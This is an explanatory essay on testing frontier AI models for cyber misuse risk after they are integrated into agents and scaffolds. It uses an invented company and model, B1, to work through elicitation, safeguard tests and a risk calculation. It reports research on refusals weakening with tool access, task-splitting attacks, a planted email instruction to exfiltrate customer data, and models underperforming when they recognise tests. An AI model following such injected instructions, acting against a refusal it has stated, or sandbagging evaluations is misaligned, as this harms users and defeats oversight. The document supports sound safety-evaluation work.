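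Feedback during the test can also affect a model's score. In half of their runs, McFadyen and colleagues had the software report to the model whether each answer was correct. With this feedback, repeated submissions added 25.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 9.3 without it. An attacker trying to break into a computer usually gets this kind of feedback. Someone following a model's advice in a laboratory might not get it for weeks, so a test that supplied it immediately could overstate the danger there.

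### Comparing scaffolds on the same model

The results for scaffolds are more mixed. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks such as web research and reading files. The simplest scaffold alternated between reasoning and acting. Another divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and a third had the model write a full plan before it could use any tools. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56 percent with the simplest scaffold and 84 percent with the three-role scaffold. GPT-5.5's scores differed by only 6 points between its best and worst scaffolds.

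The 28-point gap leaves out runs affected by a software fault, and it shrinks to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The simple loop also had a different set of tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate the scaffold's effect. More structure could lower scores. On the easier questions, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored about 23 percent with the plan-first scaffold, roughly half its best result.

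METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found little difference between METR's own general-purpose scaffolds and Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, estimated the length of task each model could complete half the time, and resampled the results to see how often one scaffold came out ahead. Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in METR's simple loop in 50.7 percent of the samples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's scaffold in only 14.5 percent. When METR raised Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, the preliminary result barely changed.

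METR plausibly suggests that this is because people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and often check the agent's work, whereas METR's tasks give the agent no human help. Both models are now several releases old, so the result may not hold for current ones.

Success rates don't show how much a scaffold affects a model's efficiency. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that the choice of scaffold changed the tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40, while success rates for the same model differed by no more than 8 percentage points. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found efficiency differences of up to a hundredfold in some cases, and that a scaffold that greatly helps one model may hinder another.

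Competent scaffolds often seem to produce similar success rates at very different costs, and the largest gaps in success rate seem to appear when a scaffold suits the model badly. Cost still affects the risk. If two scaffolds solve the same share of tasks but one uses a fortieth of the tokens, a criminal group with a fixed budget can attack up to 40 times as many targets with the cheaper one.

### The ARC-AGI-3 results

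ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple, unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. The score depends partly on how many actions the model needs compared with human players. The benchmark is useful here because the same model scored very differently with different software around it, although a high score doesn't show that a model could help with an attack.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, gives results for two scaffolds, which ARC Prize calls harnesses. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the visible notes it chose to keep, and it scored 62.7 percent at best. With the Provider Adapter, which preserved Astra's private reasoning between requests and used compaction, it scored 99.9 percent. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $18,800 compared with $26,100. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored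 96.7 percent with the Provider Adapter.

OpenAI had found a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out each game repeatedly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support its explanation.

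The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because all of them are tested the same way. For a risk assessment, the Provider Adapter result is more relevant. OpenAI uses the same two settings in its own products and offers them to developers, so a provider in its position can expect people to turn them on.

Comparing scores across the two harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although only the lower score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still a very large improvement over 7.8 percent.

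An integrator may also find a gain that the provider has missed. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that the company's open-source harness achieved that score with Claude Opus 5, whose listed score was 30.16 percent. This is a vendor's unverified claim about its own product, but it illustrates why a provider can't treat its own best configuration as the limit of the model's capability.

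### A test procedure, using B1

Brandt, the invented company with the model B1, wants to know how much B1 would help the criminal group in its cyber scenario. It has assembled 100 hard capture-the-flag tasks. A model that solves at least 40 percent of them reaches a risk tier in Brandt's internal rules and counts as a serious help to such a group. Brandt tests a version of B1 that does not refuse security tasks, so that refusals don't make the model look less capable than it is, and it tests the safeguards separately.

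Brandt first chooses configurations from its inventory: its own coding agent in unattended mode, the free scaffold that runs 20 copies of a model, and the stand-in its engineers built for the criminals' scaffold. It also includes plain chat as a baseline. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* recommends choosing a suitable baseline and the type of analysis, and running a pilot study. For its pilot, Brandt tries ten tasks to find broken tools before it pays for the full test.

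Brandt then changes one component at a time, counting tools and scaffold as one because B1 can't use a tool without software to run it. It first adds its coding agent, with the limit set at 2 million tokens per task in both chat and the agent. Next it raises the limit in chat to 20 million, and finally it runs the agent with the higher limit. All the results are invented.

| Configuration | Tokens per task | Tasks solved |
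|---|---|---|
| Chat | 2 million | 10% |
| Chat | 20 million | 12% |
| Tools and scaffold | 2 million | 30% |
| Tools and scaffold | 20 million | 45% |

The last row shows why combinations need testing. Tools and a scaffold add 20 points to the chat score, and more compute alone adds 2. If Brandt added these gains together, it would predict 32 percent, well below the tier. The actual result is 45 percent, because B1 uses extra tokens much better when it can run code and see what happens.

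Brandt could truthfully report that B1 solves 10, 30 or 45 percent of the tasks, but only the 45 percent result puts B1 above the tier. Under the Code's expected-use rule, Brandt has to count that result because its own customers can get it. Brandt sells them an agent that runs unattended for eight hours, which is long enough to use 20 million tokens.

The token budget should also depend on how much attackers can spend. Suppose a 20-million-token attempt costs €10, the same order of magnitude as AISI's average. A group with €1 million could make 10,000 such attempts with a tenth of its money, so cost would not keep it to the 2-million-token limit. B1 gained 15 points from ten times the compute. If its score rises in proportion to the logarithm of the budget, as AISI's did, it would reach 40 percent at about 9 million tokens, 4.6 times the original budget, and 60 percent at 200 million. Brandt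 should test B1 at 200 million tokens instead of trusting the extrapolation, since the curve may flatten.

Attackers can spend their budget in other ways. Wei and colleagues set a small budget of eight hours on one H100, a chip used for AI computing, and compared several uses of it: more attempts, longer attempts, better prompts, retraining the model and redesigning its workflow. They improved an agent's performance on security tasks by more than 40 percent relative to the baseline. The tasks came from a competition for high-school students and the model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, is now old, so the method is more useful than the figure. Brandt can apply it by giving its engineers a fixed sum and letting them decide how to spend it. Retraining would matter most if Brandt published B1's parameters.

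Finally, Brandt has to report the spread of results, including configurations that made B1 worse. One test of 100 tasks is also imprecise. If the tasks are a random sample of hard security tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval around 45 percent runs from about 35 to 55 percent. So Brandt's best estimate is above the tier, but B1's true success rate may not be. More tasks would narrow the interval. Repeating the same tasks would show how reliably B1 solves each one, which matters if an attacker gets only one try.

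### Signs of under-elicitation

A score is too low as a measure of capability if the test failed to bring out what the model can do. The most useful warning is a success rate that is still rising when the budget runs out. McFadyen and colleagues calculate the slope at the limit from the success rate there and at half the budget:

slope = (success at the limit − success at half the limit) ÷ log₁₀ 2

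The slope is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and a slope below 1 is treated as weak remaining growth. If B1 solves 40.5 percent of tasks with 10 million tokens and 45 percent with 20 million, the slope is 4.5 ÷ log₁₀(2), or about 15. This is well above 1, so Brandt has not found B1's limit. On AISI's set of narrow cyber tasks, all ten models still had slopes above 1 at 50 million tokens.

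A flat curve is weaker evidence than it looks, because a step limit, a time limit or poor management of the model's context can flatten it. Testers need to read the transcripts to find out why the curve is flat. When METR did so, it found that its scoring software had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. It also found that GPT-5 in Codex sometimes offered to do further work for a user who did not exist. In one task with a limited number of queries, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code repeatedly used most of them in an automated script that did not print the results. Testers can correct a scoring fault, and they can often reduce the other two problems with better instructions.

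A large jump in score after a small change in settings, as in OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 result, is another warning sign, because it suggests that other easy improvements remain. A cluster of answers just before the budget runs out is also a warning sign, because the model may be submitting unfinished work. If users of a similar model report much higher scores on comparable tasks, the provider should try their scaffold before trusting its own score.

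Even with better scaffolds and larger budgets, a model that performs worse because it recognises a test might produce a low, flat curve that looks like a genuine limit. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Making the test more like the expected use may reduce this problem, but a provider can't assume the problem is gone.

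### Does the base model still set the limit?

Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that non-model gains hardly change the risk because the base model still limits what any scaffold or amount of computing power can achieve. They concede that many of the best-known demonstrations, including the bug-hunting agent Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. If the objection is right, a provider could focus on the base model and do little testing of whole systems.

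There is good evidence that results depend partly on the underlying model. With the same Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent. In AISI's cyber tests, older models gained less from larger budgets than newer ones did. Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving on The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability.

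Goemans and colleagues reply that non-model gains increase the number of people who can do something dangerous, even if the most dangerous results still require a frontier model. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, outperformed Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. They want governance of systems to complement governance of models.

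This reply accepts much of the objection, and it is more convincing about who can cause harm than about how much harm is possible. But the objection gives a provider little excuse not to test systems. By the time Brandt assesses B1, the base model is fixed, and the open question is what people can do with it. The same model solves 10 percent of the tasks in one setting and 45 percent in another. If stronger base models gain more from tools and computing power, testing them without these will understate their capability by more.

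The objection does support doing less testing on weak models. A provider can reasonably decide not to build a dozen more scaffolds if the model solves almost none of the tasks with a competent scaffold and a large budget, its performance curve is flat, and the transcripts show no technical faults. The provider should still keep the test ready to rerun, because an improved version of the model may benefit much more from the same scaffold.

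## Testing whether safeguards hold after integration

Brandt measured B1's capability on a version that does not refuse security tasks, so those results cannot show how often the released version would stop someone from misusing it. Suppose Brandt now sends the released version 200 harmful cyber requests. In chat, B1 and its filters stop 190 of them (95 percent), and 10 get through. In Brandt's coding agent, the same trained model stops only 140 (70 percent), and 60 get through. These figures are invented, but researchers repeatedly found gaps of this kind in 2025 and 2026.

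### Refusing in words and refusing in actions

Developers teach models to refuse harmful requests mainly by training them on conversations, where the right response is to decline in writing. An agent can also respond with a tool call, which the scaffold then carries out. Training a model to decline in writing doesn't necessarily train it to withhold harmful tool calls.

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested where refusals drop by giving eight downloadable models the same harmful requests in a series of settings that moved from chat to tool use. Instructions written for an agent made little consistent difference. Showing a model the tools reduced refusals in all eight, even when the instructions told it to answer in words, and explicitly telling it to call a tool reduced them further. From the first setting to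 the last, refusal rates fell by between 15.5 percentage points (Gemma-4-12B, from 93.5 to 78 percent) and 84.4 points (Llama-3.1-8B, from 94.1 to 9.6 percent).

When tools were present, the models' internal activity still indicated that the requests were harmful, but a refusal required a stronger signal. A model may therefore detect that a request is harmful and still carry it out. The size of the drop in refusals is less certain, because Rodríguez and colleagues scored the two settings differently, using another model to judge the chat answers and a program to check the tool calls.

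In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five downloadable models 384 harmful requests each, in finance, healthcare, education and law. Of the requests that a model had refused in chat, between 10 and 52 percent led to unsafe tool calls when the model received a matching request with tools available. The tool versions named specific tools, so the wording differed as well as the setting. The lowest rate, from Command R 7B, is weak evidence of safety because that model called a tool on only 11 percent of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

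Larger commercial models show the same problem. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six leading models of February 2026 in 17,420 runs, most of them attempts to get a model to misuse sensitive data. In some runs the model refused in its written answer but made the forbidden tool call anyway, so a tester who read only the final answers would have marked those runs as safe. With instructions that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made the forbidden call in 79 percent of the runs in which it refused in writing (211 of 266), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 7 percent.

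Smaller gaps appear in models that work with images. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that access to tools raised the rate of failed refusals by 5.7 percentage points on average, and from 13.6 to 18.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. It also reports a decline in Gemini-3-Flash Agentic Vision, whose tools the researchers did not control.

The most extreme figure comes from a browser agent built on GPT-4o, now an old model. Cartagena and Teixeira cite Kumar and colleagues, who found that the agent attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks that the model had refused in chat. But people had rewritten the prompts to get past its refusals, so the browser doesn't account for the whole difference.

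### Split tasks, replaced prompts and missing filters

Cartagena and Teixeira cite an attack by Li and colleagues that split harmful tasks into individually harmless tool calls and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time.

Context can also be lost without an attacker. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested a scaffold that splits a question into sub-questions, sends each to a separate worker and combines the answers. Many of the test questions were multiple choice, and the scaffold usually dropped the answer options before the workers saw them. In a sample of 150 questions, 75 had recognisable options at the start, but no more than five still had them at any one worker. A scaffold could similarly drop the sentence that reveals a request's harmful purpose.

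Integrators also write the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Cartagena and Teixeira tested three versions. GPT-5.2 made no forbidden tool call in 31 percent of runs with a neutral prompt, 73 percent with a prompt telling it to check authorisation first, and 16 percent with one that encouraged tool use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 varied less, between 74 and 95 percent. A safety figure that depends on the provider's system prompt doesn't apply to a customer who writes a different one.

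Safety reminders work better for some models than for others. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, a reminder reduced the share of chat refusals that turned into unsafe calls from 25 to 3 percent for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 25 to 23 percent for Mistral 7B. An improvement can also be misleading. DeepSeek V3.2 made fewer forbidden calls when Cartagena and Teixeira encouraged it to use tools, mostly because it made fewer calls of any kind.

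A provider may run a filter in its own chat product but not for its API customers, or the filter may not scan the files and web pages that make up most of an agent's input. Testers therefore need to know which filters run in each integration and what text those filters scan.

### Documents and instructions from strangers

Many products search a collection of documents and pass the results to the model along with the user's question. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared five small models with and without such retrieval. On one set of harmful requests, Qwen2.5-3B refused 96 percent on its own, 68 percent with access to Wikipedia and 55 percent with one of two web-search agents. GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate fell less, from 96 percent to 85 with Wikipedia and 89 with the same web agent. Adding safety instructions raised Qwen's rate with web search to 77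 percent, still well below its rate without retrieval.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the drop in safety is largely independent of what the model retrieves, but more recent evidence doesn't fully support this. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), every model gave the most unsafe answers when a retrieved document contained the harmful answer. When the documents were on the right topic but did not contain the answer, some models were still less safe than without retrieval, while others were about as safe. A provider should therefore test with documents like those its integrators will use, including some that contain dangerous information.

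Retrieved text can also carry a prompt injection. Suppose an employee asks the retailer's customer-service assistant, built on B1, to summarise the morning's email, and one message contains an instruction to send the customer list to an outside address. The employee's request is harmless, so training B1 to refuse harmful users doesn't address the problem. B1 has to treat the instruction in the email as having no authority, even though it receives the email and the employee's request together as text. An ordinary chat test can't measure this because all the text comes from the user.

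The email does harm only if B1 follows the instruction and the system lets B1 send data out. The mail program and the model can each work as their makers intended, so the weakness may lie entirely in the connection between them. The integrator created the risk by giving one agent access to private data, text from strangers and an outgoing channel.

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports that direct prompt injection, in which the hostile text is part of the prompt itself, succeeded 76 percent of the time against a GPT-4o agent with no explicit safety step. The model is old and the setting was deliberately unprotected, so this high rate is a poor estimate for current products.

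Brandt could get its own estimate by planting instructions in emails, files and tool results while giving the agent ordinary tasks. It would count how often B1 followed a planted instruction, how often the data leaked, and how often the agent still finished the legitimate task. The last count matters because an agent that ignores every email would pass the security test but be useless.

### The same model in different scaffolds

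The most direct evidence on scaffolds comes from chemistry. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) placed four GPT models in five scaffolds designed for scientific work and tested them with 50 requests for ways to make chemicals more harmful. In the direct test, they sent each request unchanged three times and counted the attack as successful if any answer was harmful. In the adaptive test, an automated attacker reworded the request in response to the model's earlier answers.

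The table shows how many percentage points the success rate changed when Lee and colleagues added each scaffold. One request accounts for 2 points.

| Scaffold | GPT-5.2, direct | GPT-6-Luna, direct | GPT-5.2, adaptive | GPT-6-Luna, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | +2 | −2 | −20 | +22 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | 0 | +20 | +24 |
| Biomni | +22 | 0 | +20 | +26 |
| STELLA | 0 | −2 | +6 | +28 |
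| DrugAgent | +70 | 0 | +2 | +6 |

On direct requests, the DrugAgent scaffold raised GPT-5.2's rate of harmful answers from 2 to 72 percent, while STELLA left it unchanged. The rate for GPT-6-Luna, a newer model, hardly changed in any scaffold. But the adaptive attack succeeded on 2 percent of requests against GPT-6-Luna alone and on 8 to 30 percent once the model was in a scaffold. Against GPT-5.5, the attack's success rate rose from 2 percent to between 38 and 60 percent. A provider that tested only direct requests might therefore wrongly conclude that newer models had solved the problem.

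Lee and colleagues don't know which parts of the scaffolds caused these changes. They ran the adaptive attack only once, and they had GPT-5.5 judge the answers instead of having chemists check whether they would work. The results are therefore better evidence that refusals changed than that anyone could have made a more dangerous substance.

Gringras found much smaller effects in a larger experiment, with 60,112 scored answers from six models and a preregistered analysis plan. A scaffold that let the model reason and use simple tools and one that added a second agent as a critic each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. Gringras had decided in advance that effects within a 2-point margin were too small to matter. Only the scaffold that split questions up had a large effect, lowering the average by 7.3 points.

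The two results are compatible because the experiments measured different things. Gringras tested for social bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), and only a small part of the test involved harmful requests. The model had a calculator, a text search and a notepad, and it used a tool in about a quarter of the runs. The result is good evidence that an extra loop or a critic need not change a model's general behaviour, but it is little evidence about the safety of an agent that can send email or run code on someone else's computer.

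Averages can also hide large changes in particular models. On the sycophancy questions, the splitting scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4 Maverick's by 18.8. Some of these changes may come from the way the test works. Gringras found that switching the same questions between multiple choice and free answers, each with its own scoring method, moved scores by about 5 to 20 points. Testers comparing a safeguard in chat and in an agent should keep the questions and scoring as similar as they can.

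### When the system makes the model safer

CACTUS cut the adaptive attack's success against GPT-5.2 from 56 to 36 percent, although it doesn't appear to have been designed as a safeguard. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* describes a deliberate safeguard called MOSAIC, which gives an agent a separate step for safety reasoning and lets it choose refusal as an action. Without MOSAIC, GPT-4o and GPT-5 agents refused no harmful tasks. With it, they refused more than 90 percent and still completed 93 and 99 percent of harmless tasks, respectively. The original agents had no refusal mechanism, so the improvement looks larger than it would in most products.

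Permissions, by contrast, limit what happens after the model has decided to act. Cartagena and Teixeira added software that checked each tool call, blocked forbidden ones and removed personal data from the results. Under the neutral prompt, the software reduced the share of runs that leaked personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. It had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls, though the experiment could have missed an effect smaller than about 10 percentage points.

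Testers should record attempts and completed actions separately. A model that constantly tries to read forbidden files will look safe for as long as the block works if testers count only completed actions. Counting only attempts, however, gives the integrator no credit for a block that works. In one of Cartagena and Teixeira's transcripts, Claude identified a request as an attempt to manipulate it, reasoned that the tools had their own access controls, and then tried to read four production passwords and keys. The controls stopped it in that run, but the same calls would have succeeded in a system without them.

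Human approval can guard against accidents and prompt injection, but not against a malicious user. An employee who has to confirm each outgoing email may notice that the assistant is about to send the customer list to a stranger. In Brandt's main cyber scenario, however, the criminal approves each command, so Brandt cannot count approval as a safeguard there. Tests of whether approval prevents accidents should involve real people and a realistic number of requests, because someone who sees 300 in a day may stop reading them.

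### Applying Appendix 3.3 to B1

Appendix 3.3 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to test their safety mitigations, including under adversarial pressure. The more a signatory relies on a mitigation to argue that a risk is acceptable, the broader and deeper the tests must be. B1's best capability score was above Brandt's own threshold for serious help to criminals, so Brandt's case depends heavily on the safeguards, and it must test them thoroughly.

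Signatories must consider how far the mitigations work as planned, how far people have circumvented or disabled them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. The rules on matching attackers and expected use apply here too, so a chat test alone would not be enough for a model that Brandt sells as an agent.

Brandt first writes down what each safeguard should do. B1 should decline harmful tasks, an input filter should catch harmful instructions, and a command filter in the agent should block dangerous commands. Brandt then sends the same 200 harmful requests to chat and to the agent. It counts a request as stopped in chat if B1 gives no harmful help, and in the agent if no harmful action is completed. It also sends 200 legitimate security tasks, because an agent that refused everything would score 100 percent on the harmful requests.

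In the agent, B1 and the input filter stop 120 requests and the command filter blocks another 20, for a total of 140. With 200 requests, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 64 to 76 percent, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap with chat. Brandt's staff then read the transcripts of the 60 failures. Ten of these requests had also got through in chat. In 24 others, B1 made tool calls for something it had refused to describe in words. In 18, the scaffold had divided the task so that no single step revealed its purpose, and in the last 8 the harmful instruction was in a file that the input filter didn't read.

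Brandt next looks at how people could get around the safeguards. Appendix 3.3 covers mitigations that "are or have been circumvented, deactivated, or subverted", which includes past failures as well as new attacks. Brandt collects reports of successful attacks on B1, its predecessors and similar models, and tries them in the agent. It also has engineers about as skilled as the criminals spend a fixed period trying to defeat the safeguards, and lets them adapt after each refusal. The results from GPT-6-Luna show how much a test with fixed requests can miss.

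Even an unskilled user can try again. If attempts were independent, a user with three tries would get a harmful request through about 14 percent of the time in chat (1 − 0.95³) and about 66 percent of the time in the agent (1 − 0.7³). Brandt should measure the real effect by repeating each request.

Deactivation is easier to test. An API customer who builds a different agent may leave out the command filter. The 20 requests it blocked would then succeed, and the share of requests stopped would fall to 120 out of 200, or 60 percent. Brandt also reruns the test with its system prompt removed and with one that strongly encourages tool use, since customers can make both changes without intending harm. If Brandt published B1's parameters, it would also have to test versions that people had retrained to stop refusing.

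The probability of future change is the hardest to estimate. Brandt can start with its own history. If one of its last four model updates lowered the share of requests stopped in the agent by more than 5 percentage points, a rough estimate for the next update is 25 percent. With two updates planned, and assuming they are independent, the chance of at least one such drop is 1 − 0.75², or about 44 percent. Four updates are very weak evidence, and the estimate leaves out newly published attacks and new tools that customers might connect. Still, Brandt can record the estimate and correct it later, which it couldn't do with a general statement that safeguards may weaken. Brandt can also use the estimate in the safety margin that the Code requires, because the margin has to allow for people circumventing mitigations.

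### Which results carry over to another architecture

No provider can repeat the full test for every customer's product. Recital (c) allows signatories to rely on earlier assessments that are "still appropriate", but the Code doesn't explain how to decide whether an assessment still is when the model stays the same but the system changes.

| Result from one architecture | How to treat it in another |
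|---|---|
| Harmful requests that the model helped with | Assume it will help again until a test shows otherwise |
| Overall refusal rate | Measure it again |
| One model's safety ranking against others | Use it as a weak guide |
| A filter's accuracy on a type of text | Reuse it only for text that reaches the filter in the same form |
| A software permission that the model can't change | Reuse it if the tool and its settings are the same |
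| Effectiveness of human approval | Measure it again if people see more requests or less detail |

Bad safety results seem to carry over to integrated systems more reliably than good ones. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) found that many questions that drew unsafe answers without retrieval also drew them with retrieval, and that retrieval led to unsafe answers to other questions as well. Exceptions such as GPT-5.2 in CACTUS are a reason to test whether integration improves safety before claiming that it does.

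Studies disagree about whether models keep their safety rankings after integration. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* concludes that the safest model without retrieval will probably also be the safest with it, though Gemma was an exception. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, however, the Qwen model was the third safest without retrieval and the least safe when it received relevant documents. Rodríguez and colleagues found only a weak relationship between their eight models' rankings in chat and their rankings when using tools. An integrator choosing between two models should compare them inside its own product.

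Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, describe a stricter rule in aviation, where engineers must test the whole system for system-level faults. They name integration failures as primary contributors to the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes, which killed 346 people. These failures included an update to the control software that the aircraft received without adequate review. AI developers have few comparable practices. Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 publications on auditing integrated AI systems and found that nearly two-thirds proposed or described a method without applying an existing one.

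Lee and colleagues recommend retesting after any change to the model, the system instructions, the tools or the way the scaffold coordinates them. They also recommend running the model without the scaffold each time, so that testers can tell a weakness in the model from one the scaffold introduced.

Brandt can keep the retesting manageable by grouping integrations again, this time by the features that affect its safeguards: who writes the text that B1 reads, whether the scaffold splits tasks, whose system prompt it uses, and which filters are active. It can run all 200 requests in its own agent and a random sample of 50 in each of the other common combinations. If the true rate is 70 percent, a test with 50 requests has a margin of error of about 13 points. This can detect a collapse in the safeguards but not a gradual decline. Brandt should therefore run the full set wherever the short test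 gives a worrying result or the possible harm is especially serious.

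## From test results to a risk estimate and a release decision

In Brandt's chat tests of B1, 5 percent of harmful requests get past the safeguards, and the model solves 10 percent of hard security tasks. In the coding agent, the figures are 30 and 45 percent. All four figures are invented for this example. To turn them into a risk estimate, Brandt also has to work out who would misuse the model, how often they would try and how much harm a successful attempt would do. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to do this before they decide whether to release a model.

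### A risk scenario that names the architecture

Measure 2.2 requires only "appropriate" risk scenarios, in an appropriate number and level of detail. A company could write "criminals use B1 to attack companies" and claim to have met it. Recital (b), Appendix 1.3.3 and the misuse rule are why a scenario needs to name the architecture, since signatories can't match the abilities of attackers it doesn't describe.

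In Brandt's longer version, ten experienced criminals with €1 million run 20 copies of B1 in a scaffold that can run code and reach outside networks. Nobody approves individual commands, and the scaffold splits each break-in into steps that look harmless. The group breaks into a payroll company that supplies software to hundreds of hospitals and locks the hospitals' records all at once.

Brandt can tell from the tools and the number of copies which capability results apply, and from the splitting which safeguards it must test under pressure. It can base its severity estimate on the hospitals. Brandt also writes a chat version, in which the same group asks B1 for advice and does the work by hand. Comparing the two versions shows how much of the risk comes from the integration.

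The more specific a scenario is, the less likely it is to happen exactly as written. An attack with 20 copies on a payroll company is very improbable. Brandt therefore has to estimate the risk of all attacks broadly like this one, or it will report a tiny number that means very little.

### From scenario to risk model

Measure 3.3 requires signatories to build on their scenarios with state-of-the-art risk modelling, which the Code's glossary describes as specifying the pathways through which a risk could materialise. Brandt divides its scenario into five steps, and integration affects each of them.

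| Step | What integration changes | Brandt's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tries to misuse B1 | A cheap unattended agent may attract more attempts | Records of past abuse |
| The attempt gets past the safeguards | Task splitting, missing filters, other system prompts | Safeguard tests |
| B1 solves the technical task | Tools, scaffold and token budget | Capability tests |
| The attack works on a live target | Network access and speed, against active defenders | Little; needs simulated networks |
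| The damage spreads | Number of copies, software that many victims share | Expert judgement and past incidents |

Brandt's tests cover only the second and third steps. A capture-the-flag task has no security team watching the network, so a model that solves one could still fail to break into a defended network.

### The calculation for B1

The chance that one harmful attempt succeeds, up to the point of solving the task, is the share of requests that pass the safeguards multiplied by the share of tasks the model solves:

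- Chat: 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 1 in 200
- Agent: 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.135, or about 1 in 7

A harmful attempt is 27 times as likely to succeed in the agent, because the agent lets through six times as many harmful requests and solves 4.5 times as many tasks (6 × 4.5 = 27). If the safeguards and capabilities teams never combined their results, the first would see only the sixfold increase and the second only the 4.5-fold increase.

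Suppose people make 1,000 harmful attempts a year, 900 in chat and 100 in the agent. Brandt should expect 900 × 0.005 = 4.5 successes in chat and 100 × 0.135 = 13.5 in the agent, or 18 in total. The agent receives a tenth of the attempts but accounts for three quarters of the expected successes. If Brandt had applied its chat success rate to all 1,000 attempts, it would have expected only five successes.

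Brandt has little basis for the split between chat and agent, so it tries several.

| Attempts made in the agent | Successes in chat | Successes in the agent | Total | Agent's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.95 | 1.35 | 6.3 | 21% |
| 10% | 4.5 | 13.5 | 18 | 75% |
| 30% | 3.5 | 40.5 | 44 | 92% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 67.5 | 70 | 96% |

The agent produces more successes than chat once 1 attempt in 28, or about 3.6 percent, goes through it. Brandt can see from a rough estimate of the split that the agent deserves most of its attention, but it needs a more precise one to estimate total successes, which vary elevenfold across the table.

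The figure of 1,000 attempts is even less certain. Developers' abuse records are probably the best place to start. Anthropic, for example, studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. But that number includes only accounts Anthropic caught, and one account may make a single attempt or thousands. The 27-fold ratio and the 3.6 percent crossover don't depend on the number of attempts, so Brandt should report them alongside the total.

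Measure 3.4 requires Signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but it does not require a calculation like this. They may express the result as a score such as "moderate", a matrix or a probability distribution. Numbers can suggest more precision than the evidence supports, especially when one of them is a guess, but they let other people change an input and see how the result changes. A rating of "moderate" doesn't show whether the assessor assumed that 1 percent of attempts would go through agents or 50 percent.

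### What the calculation leaves out

Multiplying the two shares assumes that B1 solves the tasks that get past the safeguards as often as it solves any others, which could easily be wrong. A long, difficult attack takes more commands, which gives the command filter more chances to stop it, so the attacks that get through may be mostly simple ones. People skilled enough to evade the filter may also be better at guiding the model. If 30 percent of attempts pass and B1 can solve 45 percent of tasks, the true success rate could in principle be anywhere from zero to 30 percent, depending on how many of the attempts that pass involve tasks B1 can solve. Brandt can measure the rate directly by giving the released version, with its safeguards on, complete attacks to carry out in a simulated network.

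The split of attempts between chat and agent can also depend on the success rates. Criminals who fail in chat and hear that the agent works will switch to it. Brandt's past records may therefore understate the agent's share. If half of all attempts moved to the agent, the total would rise from 18 to 70.

The calculation also treats all successes as equally harmful. In chat, B1 might write one working attack that a person still has to carry out, while the agent could continue through the victim's network. If the agent's successes do three times as much harm on average, its share of the total harm rises from 75 to 90 percent. Even an accurate average may mislead, because systemic risk concerns rare and very large events, and the attack on the payroll company could do more damage than the other 17 successes together.

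Some of the 18 successes would have happened without B1, since ten experienced professionals can solve many security tasks themselves. In its September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) tries to measure uplift, meaning how much more harm attackers cause with AI than without it, and looks at the speed, scale and depth of their operations. It sees a more pronounced risk in faster and broader operations across all stages of an attack than in the mass production of exploits. A provider that tests only whether its model can write exploits might therefore miss much of what a scaffold adds.

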